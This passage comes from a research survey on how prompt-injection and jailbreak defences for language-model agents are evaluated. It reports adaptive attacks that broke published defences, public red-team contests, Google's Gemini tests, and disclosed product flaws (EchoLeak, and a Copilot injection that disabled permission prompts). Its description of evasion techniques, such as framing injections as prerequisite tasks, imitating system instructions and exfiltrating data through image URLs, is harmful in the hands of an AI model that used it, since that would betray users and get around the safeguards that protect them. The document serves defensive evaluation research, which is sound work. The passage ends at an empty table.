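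These effects can't be added up, because they depend on one another. An attacker with one attempt can't use feedback, and in the history experiment extra attempts didn't help without it. The studies also used different targets and counted success differently, so they support only a rough ranking. When a test prompts a model once, most of the shortfall probably comes from the combination of missing feedback and too few attempts, both of which an evaluator can fix without training anything. The choice of attacking model comes next. In a single scenario it can account for the whole shortfall, as it did when GPT-5.4 lost all 20 battles and Gemini won most of them.

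Whether the attacker is prompted matters least when it is a large model with good instructions and plenty of feedback. The remaining gap ranged from nothing in Zhou and colleagues' tests to 16 points in AgentDojo. But in OpenAI's ten tasks, the gap appeared on the hardest ones, where a larger budget did not help GPT-5.5. A clean result is supposed to rule out faults like these, which remain after the easy attacks have failed.

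## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

Weak attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is, as researchers working on image classifiers learned years ago. Slight changes to an image could make a classifier err, and researchers kept publishing defences against this. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke many of those defences by adapting simple, well-known attacks to each one. Some defences had made it harder for an attack program to steer its search for errors but had not removed the errors. A claim of robustness therefore needs a test by someone who knows how the defence works and tries hard to get around it.

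Nasr and colleagues think that people who build defences for language models have mostly ignored this lesson. They also point out that standard programs that need little compute find errors in image classifiers far better than any person can, but that no equivalent exists for language models. Skilled people often beat the automated attacks on language models, so whoever tests a defence has to work out a suitable attack each time.

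### Twelve defences

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested 12 recent defences. The original evaluations had typically used known attacks, or a general-purpose optimiser with a small budget that was not adapted to the defence. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters meant to recognise attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

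For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to break it. They attacked eight in AgentDojo, using their evolutionary search and a public contest. They attacked the other four with reinforcement learning, and also used a gradient attack on RPO.

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. It also had a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported 2%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the target to do the attacker's task instead of the assigned one, with over 80% accuracy.

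The detailed AgentDojo results vary more. In this table, the agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the column is labelled otherwise. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
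| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | – | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from running it on MetaSecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more vulnerable model, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%. Running the fixed attack on that model with and without the defence was enough to show that Spotlighting did very little there, so a stronger attack wasn't needed.

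The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of the same undefended scenarios. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

The table also doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. With Spotlighting, the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47%, a large drop for a sample of 80 scenarios. However, they ran only one search per scenario, and they expect more searching would break GPT-5 Mini too.

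### Why the defences failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are based on the idea that an injection distracts the model from what the user asked for, so they put more emphasis on the user's request. A common type of successful attack presented the attacker's action as something the agent had to do before it could complete that request. Emphasising the request doesn't help against this, and might give the model another reason to carry out the attacker's action.

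The trained models had learned from attacks that their developers generated in advance. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly got past this training by imitating system-level instructions. Training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks similarly gave little protection. They became somewhat more robust, at least to attacks of the same kind, when new attacks were optimised against them throughout training. OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red follows this approach.

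The filters had to classify text with little information about the task. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, such as a company policy about which file to delete after moving a meeting. A filter strict enough to block these would also block many real notes. Protect AI and PIGuard were already so strict that the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its users' tasks, down from 74%.

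Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. The successful attacks redefined the terms of the task without obviously overriding the model's instructions, so the target did the attacker's task and the text still passed the check.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the incoming text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it quickly wrote injections that took effect only when the agent wasn't summarising, and success rose to 95%. So hiding the design gave some protection,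 but not nearly enough to make MELON a strong defence.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%.

That comparison favours the humans because it pools the results of everyone who tried a scenario and compares them with one run of the search, without restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them and the other two did worse than the search, so the automated attack was about as good as a committed individual. The pooled figure is still the relevant one for finding out whether anyone can break a defence, since a released product also faces many people at once.

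The share of contest submissions that succeeded is much less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is very unlikely to make injections easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they submitted. The scoring rewarded short attacks, which gave people a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

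### Fitting the attack to the defence

A search attack gets more attempts than a fixed list, receives feedback, and can tailor its text to the defence, so the results so far don't show how much the tailoring matters. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, come closer to isolating its effect. They tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna 7B, and six of those on an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They had the weights of the agents and the filters, and attacked mostly with versions of GCG, the gradient search over tokens.

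One defence paraphrases incoming text, which tends to garble an optimised string. To get around it, the researchers optimised a string whose paraphrase would still contain the attack. To pass a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, they used a method that builds the string from more natural wording. Against detectors, they optimised the string simultaneously to make the agent call the attacker's tool and to make the detector classify the text as harmless. The ordinary strings in the table come from running GCG with no defence in place.

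| Defence and agent | Ordinary optimised string | String fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Every fitted attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases, against all the defences on both agents. One trained detector had caught 61% of the plain injections, but it caught 1% of the fitted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

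The models are small and old, and few attackers would have such complete access. The headline comparison also makes the defences look less useful than they were. Against undefended agents, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama, and the fitted attacks mostly exceeded both figures. But the plain injections contained no optimised string, so the right baseline is the success rate of the strong attack on an undefended agent.

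People can do this kind of fitting without access to weights. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model resisted known injections much better than the version before it. A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for it using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then tried them on held-back tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need a detailed copy of the system to practise on.

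CAISI also found that retries raised the average attack success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty.

### Google's tests of Gemini

The most detailed comparison of old and new attacks comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports how Google DeepMind tested eight defences on its own model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the test scenario, a user mentions a passport number and later in the conversation asks for a summary of a calendar event. An outsider has planted text in the event that tries to make Gemini copy the number into the event's description, where the outsider can read it.

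The researchers developed injections with three automated attacks. One was a version of TAP, one used a critic model to suggest improvements, and one added random tokens and kept those that made success more likely. They tested each injection on conversations they had not used to develop it. The table gives the share of those conversations in which the best injection from any of the three attacks worked. With no defence, the share was 100%.

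| Defence | Injections developed without the defence | Injections developed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing the incoming text | 77% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75% |
| Gemini checks the text and its own response | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier that sees the incoming text and the response | 68% | 15% |
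| Warning placed after the incoming text | 6% | 11% |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

For two of the defences, attacks that took the defence into account did worse than attacks that ignored it. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search a noisy signal, much as some image defences had. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the old injection, so the weaker adaptive results don't make the defences stronger than they first appeared. An evaluator therefore has to run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate. Running only the adaptive attacks would have put the success rate against the first classifier at 15% instead of 68%.

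The warning and the second classifier held up well. The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, and the classifier checks whether the response makes sense given only the user's request. The classifier may have done well because the attacker's text never reaches it directly. Both results come from one narrow scenario, in which the attacker needs a single extra tool call. Shi and colleagues think both defences probably overfit to this scenario and may struggle against multi-step attacks. The warning would also hinder users who want Gemini to send private information to someone they trust.

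Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when the researchers attacked Gemini 2.5 directly, a calendar injection found with TAP worked in 94.6% of conversations. They say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these new attacks.

They are right, although the gap between 18% and 94.6% exaggerates the point, because 18% is an average over many injections and 94.6% is for the best injection in one scenario. With the best TAP injection on each version, the rate falls from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar and from 99.8% to 53.6% for a similar scenario with email. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the training seems to have helped much more with the tool it covered.

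The random-token attack succeeded in 98.6% of calendar conversations on Gemini 2.0 but never worked on Gemini 2.5. An evaluator who had only that attack would have given Gemini 2.5 a perfect score, even though another attack could break it almost every time.

More recently, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did well against a live attacker, GPT-Red, but that result covers a limited set of attacks, as do the results for the warning and the classifier.

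### When old attacks are enough

Attackers can sometimes break a defence without adapting their attacks to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences with 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources, without adjusting the prompts to any defence. The targets were six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

Most of these defences were designed to counter attacks like GCG, whose strings are improbable, short and easily broken by changing a few characters. The collected prompts are fluent requests that use role-play or hypothetical scenarios, or spread the request over several messages. A perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 records. Erase-and-Check deletes words from the end of a prompt to uncover the harmful request, and the number deleted made no difference. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies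 of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses, but changing the characters increased the attacks' success rate. A monitor for conversations turning harmful raised no alert during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

These results don't contradict the mathematical guarantees of SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, which apply only if the harmful part of the prompt is a short suffix. In these prompts, the attack is spread across the whole text. The claims made for the perplexity filter were likewise limited to unusual-looking strings. The monitor's result is harder to interpret because its designers had not specified how to add up the evidence over a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues had to supply their own rule.

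A fixed set of attacks can thus show that a defence fails, provided they differ from the attacks its designers had in mind.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They add that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker who knows the design. A critic might object that few real attackers have that much computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes an impossible amount of computation, as with encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

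The objection hardly matters for many of the results, because the attacks needed few resources. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. The objection matters more for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, because those attacks came from a model trained for the purpose, and the results don't show that an attacker with fewer resources would have succeeded.

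Failed attempts may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing power. A stranger who sent an office assistant 46 suspicious emails might well get noticed. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the stranger can practise on their own account and send the victim only the email that worked. In the attacks on Gemini, the researchers likewise optimised each injection on made-up conversations and then tested it on new ones. A company's private assistant is harder to copy, though CAISI's attacks also worked in environments the team had not used to develop them.

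A related complaint is that some attackers in these studies could see information that an outsider can't. The search attack received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and several of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the target assigned to words. Nasr and colleagues list different levels of access but don't answer this complaint directly. Shi and colleagues argue that access to probabilities is realistic because attackers can often approximate them indirectly. An attacker can also download published filters such as Protect AI and PromptGuard and read their scores.

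Attacks that did without such information provide better evidence on this. The contestants saw no confidence scores and still succeeded in all 29 shared scenarios. In Google's tests, TAP used only the target's replies and was usually the most effective of the three attacks. Extra access probably reduced the effort some attacks needed, but most of the conclusions don't depend on it.

The most persuasive objection is that a defence can be useful even if experts can break it. Nasr and colleagues agree for filters, which they call a useful but limited part of a broader defence. How useful a defence is depends on how much it disrupts the agent's ordinary work. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median length of a successful search from 13 queries to 46 and stopped the fixed attack completely, but the agent then failed at most of its ordinary work. MELON stopped the fixed attack with less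 disruption. Spotlighting did not reduce the number of completed tasks, and raised the median from 13 queries to 14. An operator who mainly worries about copied attacks could reasonably choose MELON, as long as nobody describes it as robust to a determined attacker.

### Weak tests and weak defences

When a stronger attack raises the success rate from near zero to 90%, it shows that the original test was too weak to support the claim made for the defence. The defence may still have some effect, which can be measured by running the same strong attack on the undefended target. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 95% with Prompt Sandwiching and 71% with PIGuard. Prompt Sandwiching was therefore weak, while PIGuard had a real effect, though a far smaller one than the fixed attack's 0% success rate against it had suggested.

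The evidence that published defences were weakly tested is therefore much stronger than the evidence that defences in general are worthless. The evidence of weak testing comes from four studies with different attacks and targets, and in one of them the developer, Google, corrected its own earlier measurement. The studies are not fully independent, because seven researchers worked on both Google's tests and the re-test of the 12 defences. Those 12 were also not a random sample, which limits what they show about defences in general. Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover a range of techniques and left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections in most of their scenarios could not have changed the plan.

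Prompted attackers accounted for much of the stronger attacks' success. The search attack that broke Spotlighting, MetaSecAlign and MELON used a prompted model to write its injections. It received feedback from the target system and had many attempts in which to use it, unlike the fixed attack that had failed on GPT-5 Mini.

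## What released systems show

The attackers compared so far mostly worked in test environments built by researchers. Operators want to know whether the results carry over to commercial models, which thousands of strangers may attack in their own ways. Public contests provide the closest available evidence.

### Two public contests

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute. As Zou and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, some of them not yet released. In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to show a patient anyone else's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, including some against every model in every type of task.

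Those totals imply a success rate of 3.4%, but the paper's table gives 12.7%. The paper defines the rate as a share of user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts, which probably explains the difference. By that measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect injections 27.1%. The two kinds had different goals, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but indirect injections succeeded more often in every category that included both.

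A second contest in late 2025 tested only indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most of them, a successful attack also had to stay hidden from the user. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a warning about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

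Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks when the contest ended. An evaluator who made 300 independent attempts of average contest quality on Opus 4.5 would have a 22% chance of seeing no successes.

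Both contests used commercial models but not the finished products built on them. The tools were mostly simulated, and in the second contest the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the 13 models. Participants could also see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than a real outsider would usually know.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the agents' single-turn vulnerability. That claim is too strong because more skilled people could have done better with the same generous access that participants had. The researchers also counted every attempt that participants did not submit for judging as a failure. Of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

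Testing only single-turn attacks restricts the attacker. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experts to attack four defences through an ordinary chat interface. The experts succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks, and the published collection of their successes contains 2,912 messages in 537 conversations. Few automated attacks at the time used more than one turn, so the comparison can't show how much of the experts' advantage came from being human and how much came from having a conversation. It did show that developers had been testing defences against attacks that were easier to stop than those ordinary users could attempt.

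### Who enters, and what they copy

Contest participants choose to enter, and most are not experts. In the second contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. The most widely successful attack was a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. Near-copies of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 came from one person. An average over all attempts is a poor measure of what that person could do to a particular product. For an operator worried about a determined expert, the number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is a better figure to start with.

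Prizes affect which attacks people try. The first contest paid out $171,800, divided among rewards for the total number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break something. Rewards for volume encourage people to reuse a working attack on easy targets, while rewards for being first encourage them to explore. It is hard to say whether these incentives, on balance, make the models look more or less robust.

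Participants can also carry an attack from one model to another. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest late, after participants had found attacks that worked on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. The second contest hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. The large gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore probably real, although much of Gemini's poor result comes from computer-use attacks, which succeeded 16.2% of the time.

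### Replaying the contestants' attacks

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

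These replays transferred much better than those of Jain and colleagues, which worked on other models in only 11.8% of trials. Contest participants had often adapted their attacks from one model to the next, so many of the saved attacks had in effect already been shown to transfer. Attacks that beat a robust model may also exploit weaknesses that most models share.

A fixed list of attacks can be a hard test if the attacks are recent and beat strong models. Zou and colleagues made a list of 4,700 attacks from their contest. Within 10 to 100 tries per scenario, these attacks produced violations in nearly every scenario on most of the 19 models tested, including two that had not been in the contest.

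Such a list becomes less useful as developers learn from it. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their models so that they can improve the models.

### Developers' reports

Developers now often test their models with Gray Swan's attackers as well. The company has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026. It also makes Shade, an automated attacker trained to attack models, which Anthropic has used. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers both Shade and the contest.

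This makes the reports easier to compare, but they may also share blind spots. Developers also sponsor the contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper that ranks their models. Hiding the models' names from participants limits how much these ties could have influenced the attacks, but not how much they could have influenced the choice of scenarios.

Other developers measure their rates differently. OpenAI's rate of under 4% for GPT-5.6 counts single attempts by its trained attacker, whereas Google's tests of Gemini kept only the best of several optimised injections. The same model could therefore score far higher on Google's measure. A percentage in a system card, the safety report published with a model, is of little use for comparing companies unless the card also specifies the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the judge.

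### An outside test of three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models from outside the company. He sent 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later to Fable 5.1, without the filters and monitoring of a finished product. The attackers were prompted open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and no refusal training. They used tree search (TAP), iterative refinement (PAIR), and a single persuasive rewrite of the request with no feedback. A fourth, static method disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as by encoding it.

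| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement, on part of the requests | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The first and last rows use different units, so the 50-fold difference between tree search and the fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 may overstate the gap. The first row counts a whole search as one attempt, whereas the last counts each of the six disguises separately. The disguises produced 80 successes, so they broke at most 1.0% of the requests. The adaptive attack's success rate per request was still at least eight times as high, and a developer who had tested only the disguises would have badly underestimated the risk.

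On the same two attacks, tree search and persuasion, Fable 5.1 had a combined rate of 8.2%, compared with 2.7% for its predecessor. Franco replaced the attacking model with a newer one between the two rounds of testing, so the increase could be due to the new attacker, lower robustness in Fable 5.1, or both.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for every method, whereas success with persuasion rose much more. This isn't convincing, because a single rewrite gets only one chance and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can make up for weak writing with more tries. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would answer the question, but he has not done this.

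Empty replies are another explanation for tree search's low success rate on Fable 5. The model returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts in the two shared tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. An empty reply still blocks a harmful request, but a model that often returns one may also fail to answer legitimate requests. The study did not measure this.

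Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful. This threshold affects the ranking. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have done slightly worse than Fable 5.1 (10.4% versus 9.9%). Fable 5 did best under every rule. The panel reviewed only replies that a first judge had flagged, so it could not catch successful attacks that the first judge had missed.

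More than half of the tree search's apparent successes on each Fable model came in its first round, and Franco concludes that further rounds add little. But the search stopped after three rounds, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment, success was still rising after 15. The attackers were also probably much less capable than their targets. The rates are good evidence that low-budget prompted attacks can break these models, but not of how often a frontier attacker with a larger budget would succeed.

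### Models that looked safer under attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses only static attacks, which do not change in response to a model's replies. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark sends 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then rewritten with published jailbreak techniques. The models have no tools, and each attack is a single message. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the attacks.

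For Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, the share fell. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may not have understood some of the rewritten requests, or may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused regardless of content. The judge may also not have decoded some of the harmful replies. The results do not show which explanation is right.

None of these explanations would make the models safer against a real attacker, who can always send the plain request.

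The average also includes weak attacks. Across the eight models, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other categories did so only 12% to 15% of the time, barely above the rate for plain requests. A model could therefore have a good average and still be vulnerable to role-play. Readers can't check for this, since MLCommons withholds each model's results by category, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. The researchers also tuned the attacks on three older models, which might have made the attacks less suitable for the newer ones.

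The judge also made many errors on a set of responses that people had labelled, missing 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if every reply were safe, and the benchmark's overall rates are 11.1% and 18.7%. The labelled set probably contained more replies that are hard to judge and fewer plain refusals. Its error rates therefore can't be used to correct the headline figures, and small differences between models deserve little weight.

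### Fifteen thousand prompts from 808 seeds

IBM's work on LLMON shows how much a reported attack success rate can depend on the choice of test. LLMON is a notation that marks which parts of a model's input are instructions and which are only data. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) trained two small research models to use it. On one published set of injections, attacks on the larger model succeeded 0.02% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a conventionally trained version. On a second published set, the rates were 3.1% and 52.8%.

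IBM's security team then tested the models with ARES, a program that expanded 808 seed prompts into about 15,000 attacks using eight strategies. Most strategies added fixed kinds of text around the seed. The most advanced was a version of Crescendo in which DeepSeek-V3.2 conversed with the target for up to 20 turns. Against the larger LLMON model, indirect injections succeeded 20.2% of the time, direct attacks 67.3% and Crescendo conversations 63.0%.

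The training still helped a great deal, since indirect injections had succeeded 99.3% of the time on the conventional version. LLMON can't do much about direct attacks, as Shbita and colleagues say plainly, because the harmful instruction comes from the user and is correctly marked as an instruction. But their abstract gives only the results on the published sets, so someone who read only the abstract might expect nearly all injections to fail.

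The 15,000 attacks provide less evidence than their number suggests because they are variants of only 808 seeds, about 19 per seed. If outcomes for variants of the same seed had a correlation of 0.5, the attacks would provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Adding more variants of the same seeds would improve the estimate very little.

The headline figures in these reports come from very different attackers:

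| Source | Headline result | Attacker behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, contest | Every model broken in every type of task | People with live feedback |
| Zou and colleagues, benchmark | Nearly every scenario broken within 10 to 100 tries | Static replay of people's attacks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts | People with live feedback |
| Franco | 2.7% to 8.2%, by model | Prompted: tree search and single rewrites in equal numbers |
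| Maple and colleagues | Unsafe replies up by 7.6 percentage points | Static attacks |
| Shbita and colleagues | 0.02% to 5.6%, by model and test | Static attacks |
| *GPT-Red*, on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts | Trained attacker with live feedback |

The lowest figures in the table come from static attacks on a small research model, and they provide very little evidence of how that model compares with GPT-5.6 or any of the Claude models.

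### Attacks on deployed products

Security researchers have also successfully attacked released products. In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and files. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed meant for a human reader, which helped it get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. It put confidential text into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that text to the attacker when it loaded the image. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

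A prompted attacker with feedback could plausibly have written such an email. But the test would have found the leak only if the test system had included Copilot's document search, its filter, and the software that displays its answers, and if the judge had checked for data leaving through an image address. A judge that checked only whether the assistant sent an email would have recorded a successful theft as a failed attack.

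In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, disclosed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Text in a project's files could instruct Copilot to change a settings file so that it no longer asked for permission before running commands. Copilot could then run the attacker's commands on the programmer's computer.

Testing could have found this one more easily, because it required no unusual wording. But the evaluator would have had to give the attacker the goal of changing the agent's permissions, or enough freedom to discover that step. An attacker told only to make the agent run a forbidden command might have kept failing at the confirmation request. In the late 2025 contest, some injections were meant to make a coding agent start with its permission checks off.

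Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could have done but not how often criminals succeed. Neither involved an agent exceeding its authority with no attacker present, a failure that a test made up of hostile inputs may never trigger.

### Whether the laboratory rankings hold

In most laboratory comparisons, attackers that adapt do better than static attacks, and Franco's results for commercial models agree. But this ranking holds best when the attacks have similar goals and equally skilled authors. The contestants' old attacks still broke most models, even though they were a fixed list. Fixed direct attacks did slightly better than a prompted attacker with 20 turns of conversation on IBM's larger model, but worse on the smaller one.

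Where people fall in the ranking is much less certain. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's trained attacker found more working attacks than the human contestants on the late 2025 scenarios, whereas the contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues collectively beat an automated search. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the automated attackers were different and because "people" can mean an average entrant, the best one, or everyone's successes combined.

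None of these studies compared people, prompted attackers and trained attackers on the same finished product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, to attack the software that developers use to run their agents. The contest's results would help most if the organisers also ran automated attackers on the same systems.

Until someone does this, the laboratory rankings are a reasonable guide to which attacker will find more ways to mislead a model, but a much weaker guide to which will break a product. EchoLeak depended on how a browser loads images, and the GitHub flaw depended on who could edit a settings file. No attacker can find faults like these if the evaluator leaves those parts of the product out of the test.

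## AI tutors and graders as a test case

The people most likely to attack an AI tutor or grader are the students using it, who want answers or better marks. Few of them know much about attacking language models, but they have a whole term to try different approaches and can tell one another what works.

### Who would attack, and why

An AI tutor should guide a student towards a solution without giving it away. Researchers call it answer leakage when the tutor discloses the final solution anyway. Students who want to finish their homework quickly have an obvious reason to cause leakage, but it harms their own learning. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a large experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse in unassisted exams than students with no access. Under the distinction that Siu and colleagues draw,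 extracting an answer is closer to a direct injection than to a jailbreak, because stating an answer is harmless in most settings. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little to prevent answer leakage.

A student may also hide instructions in work that a model will mark. This is an indirect injection, because the grader's user is the teacher. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) notes that such a student would want to avoid detection by human markers, and considers white text, which a model can read but a person can't see on a white page. Similar attacks have already occurred in academic publishing. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, relays a news report that found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

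An outsider can use an agent to obtain pupils' records only if the agent can access them and also reads text from outside the school, such as an email or a shared worksheet. The studies of tutors and graders below do not test this. The closest evidence is the work on office assistants, particularly Google's tests, which used text planted in a calendar event to try to extract a passport number from Gemini.

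A chatbot can also harm children when nobody is attacking it. A nine-year-old might ask it about something frightening, and a test made up of hostile messages may never include that question.

| Person | Aim | What they control | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
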